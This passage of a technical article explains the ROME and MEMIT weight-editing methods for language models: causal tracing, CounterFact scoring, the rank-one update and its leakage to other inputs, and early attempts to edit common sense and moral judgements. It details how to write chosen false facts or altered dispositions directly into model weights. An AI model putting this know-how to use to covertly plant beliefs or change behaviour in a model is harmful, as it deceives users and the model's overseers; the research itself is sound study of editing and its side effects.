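# Editing model behaviour with ROME and MEMIT: how specific the edits are and what they damage

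## What ROME and MEMIT were built to do, and how edits are judged

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) and Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer (MEMIT) change the output of a trained language model by calculating new values for some of its weights. Fine-tuning runs a model on examples and adjusts the weights over many small steps. ROME takes a single statement, such as "The Space Needle is located in Paris", computes one weight change that makes the model complete the sentence that way, and adds the change to one matrix. MEMIT does this for thousands of statements at once and spreads the change over several layers. Researchers at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion published both methods in 2022.

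ROME and MEMIT were built to edit facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, present ROME as a tool for studying how a model stores knowledge, not as a practical way to train large models. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, had a more practical aim for MEMIT, which was to replace obsolete information and add specialised knowledge without the expense of retraining. Other researchers have since used the two methods to edit moral judgements, personality, toxicity and evaluation style. How narrowly such an edit acts, and what else in the model it damages, depends a good deal on which part of the network it changes.

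### The MLP layer as a store of keys and values

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which most of the ROME experiments ran. Each layer adds to what is already there:

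new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. Its final state at the last token of the prompt determines the model's prediction of the next word.

Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each token separately. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives the idealised example of a sentence about Michael Jordan that ends in "basketball". An attention head first brings "Michael" to the token "Jordan". MLP layers at that token combine the two into a representation of the player and add facts about him to the residual stream. Another attention head then carries the relevant fact to the position where the model predicts "basketball".

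Two matrices do the MLP's work. The up-projection matrix U turns the token's vector x into a longer one, typically four times as long according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A non-linear function σ acts on each entry of the result. The down-projection matrix W then brings it back to the width of the residual stream. Leaving out some constants:

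k = σ(Ux), and the layer's output is Wk

The vector k is the key and the output is the value. These terms go back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), in which Mor Geva and colleagues pointed out that these equations are almost identical to those of an older design, the key-value neural memory. They interpret each entry of the long vector as a separate memory, in which one vector in the first matrix detects a pattern in the text and the corresponding vector in the second matrix makes the words that tend to follow that pattern more likely.

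Meng and colleagues base ROME on a coarser interpretation, treating the whole of k as one key and W as a linear associative memory. This means that training has fitted the single matrix W so that multiplying it by any of a great many keys gives roughly the right value. To add a fact, ROME uses a closed-form equation to compute a slightly different matrix that returns a new value for one chosen key and changes the values for the other keys as little as possible.

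Both methods represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit changes the object, for example from Seattle to Paris. ROME first runs the model on short texts made of a few random words followed by "Space Needle", and averages the keys at the last token of the name. It then uses gradient descent to search for a value vector that would make the model continue the prompt with "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that token. A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. ROME then changes the weight matrix W so that the key returns the new value. The edit takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL with a single graphics card.

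### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose the last subject token and a middle MLP layer based on an experiment they call causal tracing, which runs the model three times on one prompt.

In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the experimenters record every internal state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, which usually spoils the prediction. In the restored run, they add the noise again but overwrite one chosen state with its clean value and let the computation continue. The indirect effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large effect means the state carries much of the information the noise destroyed.

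"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports averages over 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The correct word had a mean probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, a gap the paper gives as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the full residual-stream state at the last subject token, at layer 15, raised the mean probability by 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP contributions at that token raised it by at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

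The figures of 6.6 and 1.6 come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together. Restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect, which fits poorly with the idea that one layer holds the fact. Meng and colleagues concluded only that the middle MLP layers together accumulate information about the subject, and conjectured that an editor could store a fact in any one of those layers. A further test supports the role they give to MLPs. They repeated the restoration with the MLP outputs at the subject token frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring states in higher layers still did. Freezing attention outputs produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

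Individual statements do not always follow the average. In a sentence about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". In one about where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, it was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered.

The pattern has held up in some other models but not all. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) found the same strong effect at the last subject token in Mamba, a language model with neither attention nor MLP layers, and rank-one edits worked there too. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and found the original pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen-based models early attention contributed more than the MLPs. The Qwen result is somewhat uncertain because severing the early attention layers in those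 models barely reduced the effect. Choe and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the severing test, and a blunter test, which zeroes each module's output, supported their interpretation.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) propose a more serious revision, calling the view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They searched LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer correctly. The sets averaged about six layers in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding, and often skipped layers in between. In roughly four out of five cases, a different, deeper set also worked, though they could not tell whether the models normally use these backup routes. ROME can still change an answer even if facts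 are not stored in specific layers, because an edit needs only some stage that the computation passes through. Which layer is best to edit is also a separate question from which layer a trace points to.

### Scoring an edit

Most work on editing uses measures from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues compiled for the ROME paper. Each record specifies a false fact to write into the model, chosen so that the model initially scores it lower than the true one. For example, record 1067 changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow.

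Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, here "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new answer, "Glasgow", is more probable than the original, "Ankara". This is a weak test, since some third word may be more probable than either.

Generalisation is how often the model gives the new answer in rephrased or related cases where it should. The record has two paraphrases, including "Gazi University is headquartered in". It also has prompts that draw on the fact indirectly, such as one about the restaurants around the headquarters. Researchers compare the text the model generates from these prompts with reference articles about things that are in Glasgow. According to the project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the purpose of this measure is to distinguish a change in knowledge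 from a superficial change in wording.

Specificity, which many papers call locality, is how far answers outside the edit's intended scope stay unchanged. Ten prompts test this with the headquarters of other organisations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society. "Ankara" should remain more probable than "Glasgow" for all of them. Meng and colleagues chose such near neighbours because their keys are likely to resemble the edited one.

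Capability preservation is how far general skills such as reasoning, coding and instruction following survive the edit, and record 1067 has no test for it. CounterFact's closest measure is a fluency score, which falls when the model starts to repeat itself. The specificity prompts also miss damage to other facts about Gazi University, because they keep the relation and change the subject. This kind of damage appeared after ROME edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, when one continuation described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift and note that it is hard to detect with numbers.

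### The results of 2022

The ROME paper used CounterFact to compare ROME on GPT-2 XL with three other methods: fine-tuning one MLP layer, a constrained version of that fine-tuning that limits how far each weight may move, and MEND, which trains a second network to predict weight changes. ROME performed best overall. Each test made one edit to a fresh copy of the model. The MEMIT paper later made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. All scores are percentages.

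| Model and method | Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 1 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 1 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
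| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

After plain fine-tuning, the model learned the new answer but also gave it for most neighbouring subjects. Constrained fine-tuning mostly avoided this but failed on half the paraphrases. ROME lost under three points of specificity and generalised better than either. After 10,000 successive edits, ROME's scores were about the same as choosing at random between the old and new answers. MEMIT kept its efficacy at that scale but lost almost ten points of specificity.

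Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from edited models. The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to pick ROME's text over text from constrained fine-tuning as more consistent with the new fact. But they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, and the automatic fluency score had shown no comparable loss.

The second benchmark, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), is older and consists of questions with true answers. For example, one record pairs a question about the year the Panzer 58 was commissioned with the answer 1958. Across 10,000 records, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% of the time when the question was paraphrased. Its specificity was 24.2%, the same as the unedited model's.

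That last figure is very weak evidence that the edit did no damage. The specificity test in zsRE is one unrelated question drawn from elsewhere in the dataset; for the Panzer 58, it asks when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. GPT-2 XL answers only about 24% of these questions correctly before any edit, so it has no right answer to lose on the rest. Random questions are also unlikely to land near the edited subject, where leaks are most likely, and "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" acknowledges that the score is not a sensitive measure of damage. Plain fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's specificity by only one point on zsRE, from 24.2% to 23.2%, but by almost 38 points on CounterFact. The zsRE score can miss damage that falls well short of collapse, though it does drop when a model collapses. In the MEMIT experiments, 10,000 successive ROME edits took GPT-J from 27.0% to 0.9%.

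### From facts to dispositions

These results come from models that were small even by the standards of 2022. Each edit works in one direction only, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and they warn that even after a successful edit the model will generate plausible new claims that are probably false. In the MEMIT paper, they also exclude temporal reasoning, mathematical and linguistic knowledge, symmetric relations and procedural knowledge (how to do something). Behaviour is closer to procedural knowledge than to a fact such as a tower's location.

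A behavioural disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, which may have no words in common. For example, a model with a disposition to disapprove of lying objects when a doctor hides a diagnosis, a dealer winds back an odometer or an employee invents a reference. A disposition differs from a fact in three ways, each of which involves something that ROME and its tests rely on.

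It has no fixed subject. ROME takes its key from the last token of a name, and nearly every sentence to which an edit about the Space Needle should apply contains the words "Space Needle". The doctor, the dealer and the employee have no such name in common, so someone has to choose a token to stand in for one, and the edit will take effect wherever a key resembles the key at that token.

A disposition also has no single correct next word. The search for a value vector needs a target such as "Paris", but a disapproving reply can begin with "No", "That", "I" or "Honestly", and so can an approving one. The words that make the reply disapproving may come two sentences later. The efficacy score has the same problem, because no two words can play the role of "Glasgow" and "Ankara", whose probabilities can be compared to determine whether an edit worked.

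An edit to a model's moral judgements has no agreed boundary. CounterFact can list the organisations that the model should still place in Ankara after an edit, because Wikidata, a public database, records where they are. But no database records whether a model edited to condemn lying should also condemn bluffing at poker, planning a surprise party, or praising a bad meal to be kind. If the edited model starts to condemn bluffing at poker, one researcher can score that as generalisation and another as a failure of specificity.

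## How the weight change is computed and why it leaks

ROME and MEMIT do not use a list of prompts whose outputs should stay the same. The arithmetic of the edited matrix determines how an edit affects other inputs, and it is simple enough to calculate how much the layer's output will change for any of them.

### Choosing the key

The key at "Needle" changes a little with the words that lead up to the name, which is why Meng and colleagues average it over random prefixes:

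k∗ = average of k(xⱼ + s) over the prefixes xⱼ

Here s is the subject and k(…) is the key at its last token in the edited layer, which is layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, counting from zero. The main text of the ROME paper mentions 50 model-generated prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but the appendix on implementation lists 20, ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10 tokens. Averaging over those 20 prefixes raised ROME's combined score on CounterFact (the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity) slightly, from 86.1 with no prefix to 89.2. Longer prefixes gave 89.3, and more prefixes gave 89.2. The formulas below use the averaged key throughout, although the original code mixed it with an unaveraged one, as Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli found in *Rebuilding ROME* (2024).

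The model processes text from left to right, so the key at "Needle" holds no information about the words that follow. "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" produce the same key at that token, and the edited matrix returns the same new value for both. The weight change therefore acts on every statement that begins with "The Space Needle". Only the content of the value vector can make "Paris" the answer about location without changing the answers to other questions.

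### Searching for the value

The gradient descent that finds this vector leaves all the weights as they are. It adjusts a trial vector z, which stands in for the MLP's output at the last subject token, to reduce this loss:

loss(z) = average over prefixes of −log P("Paris" | xⱼ + p) + KL(next-word probabilities after p′ with z, without z)

The prompt p is "The Space Needle is located in", and p′ is "Space Needle is a". The log-probability term shrinks as "Paris" becomes more likely. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss falls to 0.05. The resulting z is the value v∗.

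The KL term constrains only one prompt per subject, and the loss includes nothing about the tower's architect, height or year of construction. These facts all share the edited key, so essence drift of the kind that linked a video game to Microsoft Office is a natural result. The published weights for the penalty also differ greatly. Meng and colleagues give 100 for GPT-2 XL in the ROME paper and 0.0625 for ROME on GPT-J in the MEMIT paper.

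### Inserting the pair

A great many matrices Ŵ would return v∗ for k∗. ROME picks the one that best preserves the old associations.

Put all the old keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K₀, and the old values as the columns of V₀. Suppose that training has made W the best least-squares fit, meaning that it minimises the total squared difference between WK₀ and V₀. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

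W K₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ

The superscript T turns columns into rows, so that for two vectors aᵀb is their dot product, a single number. The new matrix should minimise the same error under the condition Ŵk∗ = v∗. The standard technique for such a condition, a Lagrange multiplier, adds an unknown vector L to the equation:

Ŵ K₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ + L k∗ᵀ

Subtracting one equation from the other removes V₀, which is fortunate, because nobody has a list of the values a model has stored. Write C for K₀K₀ᵀ. This is the key covariance, and it records how strongly each entry of the key tends to be active and which entries are active together. What remains is:

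(Ŵ − W) C = L k∗ᵀ, and so Ŵ = W + L (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

To find L, multiply both sides by k∗ and apply the condition. This gives Wk∗ + L (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗) = v∗. The expression in brackets is a single number, so:

L = (v∗ − Wk∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The numerator is the gap between the value the edit wants and the value the layer gives now.

The derivation assumes that W is a least-squares optimum, which training a model to predict the next word does not guarantee. The formula can be justified without that assumption, because among all changes that send k∗ to v∗, it gives the one that moves the outputs for the old keys least in total squared distance. That total can still be small when the outputs for a few unusual keys move a long way, if the outputs for thousands of common keys barely move.

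The change is a rank-one update, the product of one column, L, and one row, (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. Being rank one restricts the pattern of the change, but not its size or the number of weights it alters. In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, and a rank-one update can alter all of its roughly ten million entries.

The update can also be large. A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the direction of the update with that of the largest piece of the edited matrix. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.98 in GPT-2 XL and 0.77 in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, a single invented fact had in effect become the largest piece of the matrix, and deleting that piece restored the model's original answer in 87% of 310 test edits. Edits stood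 out far less in Llama 3 8B, where the similarity was 0.20. Deleting the largest piece there restored only 5% of answers, while deleting the 15 largest restored 80%.

### What happens to every other key

Now send some other key k through the edited layer. Its output was Wk before the edit and is Ŵk afterwards. The difference is:

Ŵk − Wk = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The left-hand factor is the change the edit makes to the output at its own key, k∗. It does not depend on k, so the edit moves every output it affects along the same line. The fraction on the right is the **leakage**, which determines how far each output moves. At k∗ the leakage is 1. A key with a leakage of 0.3 receives 30% of the change, and a key with a leakage of zero receives none. A negative leakage moves the output in the opposite direction. The leakage is also proportional to the length of k, so a key that points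 the same way as k∗ but is twice as long receives 200% of the change.

A toy example with two-entry keys shows the part that C plays. Let the left entry stand for a feature that is common in ordinary text and the right entry for a rare one, with

C = diag(4, 1) and k∗ = (1, 1)

The notation diag(4, 1) means a matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse is diag(¼, 1), so C⁻¹k∗ = (¼, 1) and k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ = 1¼. A key (1, 0), which shares only the common feature with k∗, has a leakage of ¼ ÷ 1¼, or 20%. A key (0, 1), which shares only the rare feature, has a leakage of 1 ÷ 1¼, or 80%. Other choices of C give very different results for the same edit:

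| C | Leakage to (1, 0) | Leakage to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 1) | 20% | 80% |
| identity, diag(1, 1) | 50% | 50% |
| diag(1, 4) | 80% | 20% |
| diag(4, 0.01) | 0.25% | 99.75% |

Each row adds up to 100% because the two keys add up to k∗ and leakage is linear. In this example, C moves leakage from one feature to the other, always towards the one that was rarer in the sample, but cannot reduce the total. In the bottom row, the right-hand feature almost never occurs in the sampled text, so keys that contain it receive nearly the whole edit.

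A leakage of 20% describes the output of one layer, not how often the model gives the wrong answer. Many later layers add their own contributions, so a modest shift may not change the most probable word. The specificity score changes only when a leak is large enough to reverse the order of two answers.

### The text behind C

The protection a key receives therefore depends on the text the researchers sampled for C. Meng and colleagues drew random articles from a May 2020 Wikipedia snapshot, ran their full text through the model, and recorded the key at every token, including names, function words and punctuation. They report a sample of 100,000 key vectors. Multiplying C by a constant does not change a ROME edit, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. The edit depends only on how common each direction is relative to the others.

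Wikipedia contains many place names and dates but few apologies, refusals, jokes or requests for advice, and not much program code. If a model represents these less common kinds of text with features that seldom appear in Wikipedia, ROME's formula places only a small penalty on disturbing those features. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. It matters more for edits to behaviour than for edits to facts such as the location of a tower.

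The amount of text seems to matter much less than one might expect. Gupta, Lu and colleagues report in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) that the original MEMIT procedure runs about 44 million tokens through the model for each edited layer. (This would match the figure of 100,000 if that figure counted passages of about 440 tokens, though the ROME paper describes them as vectors.) Collecting the keys took 36 hours for GPT-J on one graphics card. In principle, far fewer tokens would be enough. The formula needs an invertible matrix, which for a single edit takes roughly as many independent keys as a key has entries (6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J).

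At that minimum, editing performance dropped. With twice the minimum, the CounterFact scores of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were nearly the same as with the full sample. Llama 2 7B needed ten times the minimum before its scores were reliably close, because many of its sampled keys were nearly identical. That was still only about 0.25% of the original 44 million tokens. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether a smaller sample does more damage to general skills. They varied only the amount of Wikipedia text, so their result does not show what would happen with a sample of conversations or code.

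AlphaEdit, a descendant of MEMIT, relies on a text sample to project edits away from protected keys. *LOKI* (2026) needs no text sample because it uses the model's own weights to determine which directions an edit should avoid.

### How much real keys overlap

Leakage in a real model would be harmless if the keys of different subjects had nothing in common. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same fraction, measures it and interprets it geometrically. Multiplying every key by C to the power −½, an operation called whitening, rescales the space so that no direction is more common than any other. Leakage is the dot product of the whitened k∗ and another whitened key, divided by the squared length of the whitened k∗. It is zero when the two whitened keys are at right angles.

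Hu and colleagues took 128 subjects from CounterFact and calculated the leakage between every pair, in every layer of 11 models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some pairs with clearly higher leakage. Larger models in the same family had fewer such pairs, and later layers had more of them than early ones. In the last layer of two Llama 3 models, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, while the angles between raw keys did not. So dividing by C separates most subjects, which fits ROME's loss of less than three points of specificity on CounterFact.

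The tail includes some unexpected pairs. In the first layer, leakage between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95 in the GPT-2 models and 1.00 in GPT-J. An edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same for the other. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also reached 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model stores closely related knowledge together. A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair end the same way. In GPT-J the first MLP operates on a token before attention has brought in any earlier words, so two names with the same last token must have identical keys. ROME edits GPT-J at layer 5, where the key includes more of the name, so these extreme cases are weak evidence about leakage at that depth.

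Edits can also leak to semantically related subjects. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) reports that, after whitening, the key for "Michael Jordan" is very similar to the key for a phrase about Kobe Bryant, another basketball player. It also reports that adding a long context lowered the whitened similarity between a subject's key and the key used in the edit to between 0.2 and 0.9. An edit to Michael Jordan may therefore affect Kobe Bryant as well, and may only partly take effect when Jordan appears late in a long document. The random prefixes of 5 and 10 tokens are too short to make the key robust to long contexts.

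### MEMIT: many facts at once

ROME imposes one exact condition, Ŵk∗ = v∗. MEMIT has to store thousands of pairs together, and it replaces the condition with a compromise. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one trade-off between preserving old associations and memorising new ones, in which ROME demands exact memorisation and MEMIT settles for a small squared error. Meng and colleagues minimise the sum of two errors:

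total error = squared error on the old pairs + squared error on the new pairs

Let K now hold the keys of the new facts, one per column, and V the values they should have. The shortfall is R = V − WK, the difference between what the edit wants and what the layer currently gives. Setting the derivative to zero, as before, yields

(W + Δ)(C₀ + KKᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + VKᵀ

and subtracting the equation for the original weights, WC₀ = V₀K₀ᵀ, leaves

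Δ = R Kᵀ (C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ has the same role as C in ROME, but its scale now matters because it is weighed against the new keys inside the brackets. Meng and colleagues set it to λ times the average of kkᵀ over the sampled text. For GPT-J they used λ = 15,000, which gives the old associations the weight of 15,000 typical keys, each counting as much as one new fact. They used 20,000 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) kept 15,000 for GPT-J but used 4,000 for a LLaMA model. There is no theoretical rule for choosing λ. When Meng and colleagues increased it, specificity and fluency rose steadily while efficacy and generalisation fell, and the overall score was best at around 10,000.

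The toy example makes the compromise visible. With a single new fact and a single layer, the formula reduces to ROME's update multiplied by

q / (1 + q), where q = k∗ᵀC₀⁻¹k∗

With C₀ = diag(4, 1) and k∗ = (1, 1), q is 1.25, so MEMIT writes 1.25 ÷ 2.25, or 56%, of the desired change at k∗, while ROME writes all of it. The key (1, 0) receives 11% of the desired change and the key (0, 1) receives 44%, which are still 20% and 80% of the change at k∗. The softer condition therefore weakens the edit without making it more selective. Multiplying λ by four cuts the share written at k∗ to 24% but leaves the relative leakage the same, so in this simple case any gain in specificity from a higher λ comes only from writing less.

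### Dividing the change among layers

MEMIT makes up much of the missing change by editing several layers in turn. On GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, the range where MLPs had the largest role in causal tracing. For each fact, it again uses gradient descent, this time to look for a vector δ that makes the new answer probable when added to the residual stream after layer 8, at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues cap the length of δ at three quarters of the original vector's length, and at three tenths on GPT-NeoX.

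The algorithm then works upwards from layer 3. At each layer it computes the keys, measures how much of δ is still missing after layer 8, and sets the current layer's target to an equal share of that remainder, split among the layers not yet edited. Layer 3 is assigned a sixth of what is missing, layer 4 a fifth, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 is assigned all of it. After each step, MEMIT runs the model again, because changing one layer alters the keys of all the layers above it.

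If every layer wrote its full share, each would contribute one sixth of δ. Suppose each writes only 56% of its share, as in the toy example, and the layers do not otherwise affect one another. Their contributions then grow from 9% of δ in layer 3 to 23% in layer 8, and total 82%. Spreading the edit across layers thus recovers much of the shortfall caused by the soft condition, and leaves the last layer with the largest change. In a test by Meng and colleagues, editing more layers improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity.

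A single MEMIT batch also handles overlap between new facts in a way that a series of ROME edits cannot. The term KKᵀ contains all the new keys, so when two of them resemble each other, the solution takes account of both. ROME uses the same C for every edit, and that C includes no trace of the facts it inserted a moment ago. As Hu and colleagues show, the shift at any key after n ROME edits is the sum of n separate leaks:

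total shift at k = Σ leakage(kᵢ, k) × (vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ is the matrix before edit i. The same sum applies to the keys of earlier edits. Each edit disturbs all the earlier ones, so only the latest is intact.

Batching does not help with two facts about the same subject, such as the Space Needle's location and its architect. MEMIT computes the key from the subject alone, so both facts have the same key, and one matrix can return only one value for it. The least-squares solution moves the matrix's output for that key toward the average of the two values.

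### What MEMIT achieved in 2022

The original experiments ran on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues increased the number of edits from 1 to 10,000. ROME, which made the edits one after another, did well up to 10 and had begun to deteriorate at 32. MEND was already declining rapidly at 6. With only a few edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT but had slightly lower specificity. Meng and colleagues attributed ROME's better generalisation to the exact condition. In the toy example, too, ROME writes more at k∗ and leaks more elsewhere.

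MEMIT also worked with 10,000 facts on the larger GPT-NeoX, though less well than on GPT-J. On GPT-NeoX, efficacy was 97.2%, generalisation was 82.2%, and specificity was 70.8%, down from 81.6% before the edits. Fluency fell slightly on GPT-J, from 622.4 to 619.9, and more on GPT-NeoX, from 620.4 to 606.4. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts achieved 99.4% efficacy and 77.0% generalisation on GPT-J, but fluency collapsed to 293.9 and the model could no longer write usable text. Efficacy and generalisation scores alone would have missed this damage. MEND had a high specificity of 83.0% because it changed almost nothing. Its efficacy was 15.7%, about the same as for the unedited model.

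On zsRE, where the facts are true, the model edited with MEMIT gave the requested answer to 96.7% of 10,000 questions and 89.7% of paraphrases. Two demonstrations were closer to practical use. After MEMIT inserted the results of the American elections of November 2022, GPT-J reproduced all of them, and 94% when the wording changed. Editing facts about 289 stars raised its accuracy in naming a star's constellation from 53% to 86%. The 10,000 CounterFact edits took about seven and a half hours on GPT-J. Most of that time was spent searching for the value vectors one at a time, but several machines could split the search and run it in parallel.

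Across 27 relations, every method struggled to change the sport an athlete plays, and MEMIT had to trade generalisation against specificity there. Athletes with similar keys, like Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, would cause this difficulty, though the experiment did not measure the keys. Mixing different relations in one batch did not make the edits worse. With up to 700 facts, the scores for a mixture were close to the average of the scores for its parts.

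In all of these results, MEMIT inserted the facts together. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) instead used MEMIT to insert 2,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J one at a time. MEMIT's efficacy was below 100% from the start, while ROME's stayed at 100% until the model collapsed. The partial writing in the toy example would produce this difference. The model lost only about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, but MEMIT's specificity fell continuously as the edits accumulated.

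## The trigger: what replaces the subject when the target is a behaviour

To edit behaviour with ROME or MEMIT, researchers still have to choose a subject whose last token supplies the key. Instead of a name, they have used a word from an everyday statement, a phrase for an action, a description of a whole scenario, or the pronoun "I".

The leakage formula makes these choices comparable. Take the whitened key of the edit and split it into a part a, which it shares with some other key, and a part b, which it does not. If a, b and the rest of the other key are all at right angles to one another, the leakage to that other key is

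|a|² / (|a|² + |b|²)

An edit therefore carries over to another sentence to the extent that the sentence shares the edited key. For facts, the shared part comes from the subject's name. An edit against lying would need a key shared by a doctor's lie and a car dealer's lie but not by an honest diagnosis.

### A word in an everyday statement

Common sense was an early test of editing without a named subject. Soil absorbs oil, but it also absorbs water and ink, so "Soil absorbs" has no single right continuation. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, therefore had GPT-2 models label whole statements true or false, and used MEMIT to correct the wrong labels. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL did no better than chance (51% and 52% on two sets of statements), and causal tracing showed no pattern. Fine-tuning on the task raised its accuracy to 77% and 74%, and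 tracing then showed clear effects at the subject, the verb and the object, in earlier layers than for encyclopedic facts.

The best token to edit depended on the dataset. On new statements from PEP3k, a dataset about what is physically plausible, editing at the verb raised the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 76.5 to 91.9. Editing at the subject, as standard MEMIT does, raised it to 84.7. On 20Q, the verb was the worst choice at 79.0 and the object was the best at 88.1. On the 20Q statements that Gupta and colleagues used for tuning, however, the subject was slightly ahead of the object, so the ranking changed even within one dataset.

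They then replaced one word at a time with a synonym. After an edit to "Soil absorbs oil", the model should also give the corrected label to "Dirt absorbs oil", "Soil consumes oil" and "Soil absorbs grease". These are the percentages of such PEP3k statements that GPT-2 XL labelled correctly:

| Token edited | New subject | New verb | New object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| Subject | 27.8 | 56.8 | 58.7 |
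| Verb | 57.4 | 34.5 | 71.1 |
| Object | 57.5 | 54.4 | 27.9 |

Whichever word supplied the key, replacing it with a synonym removed most of the benefit. The formula predicts this if "soil" and "dirt" have rather different keys.

It also predicts which other statements the edits should affect. An edit at "soil" that pushes the model towards "true" also pushes it towards "true" on "Soil absorbs fire". On PEP3k, edits at the subject wrongly changed the labels of 36% of statements with the same subject but a different object, compared with 19% of statements with a different subject. On 20Q, edits at the object wrongly changed 24% of labels when the object stayed the same and 8% when it differed. Object edits on PEP3k do not fit the prediction, since they changed about 42% of labels in both cases. Fine-tuning for a fixed number of passes was far less selective than any of these edits. It corrected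 nearly all the wrong PEP3k labels but changed about three quarters of the labels it should have left alone.

All this concerns GPT-2 models already trained on the task. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) later found commonsense knowledge spread across attention layers as well as MLP layers, so it selects three layers separately for each edit.

### An action phrase

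*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) applies CounterFact's design to moral judgements. The subject is an action, the relation is a linking verb and the object is a judgement. One edit replaces "accountability" with "self-incrimination" in "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates accountability". Another makes cheating on an exam illustrate "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The new judgements are deliberately odd, to make the test hard.

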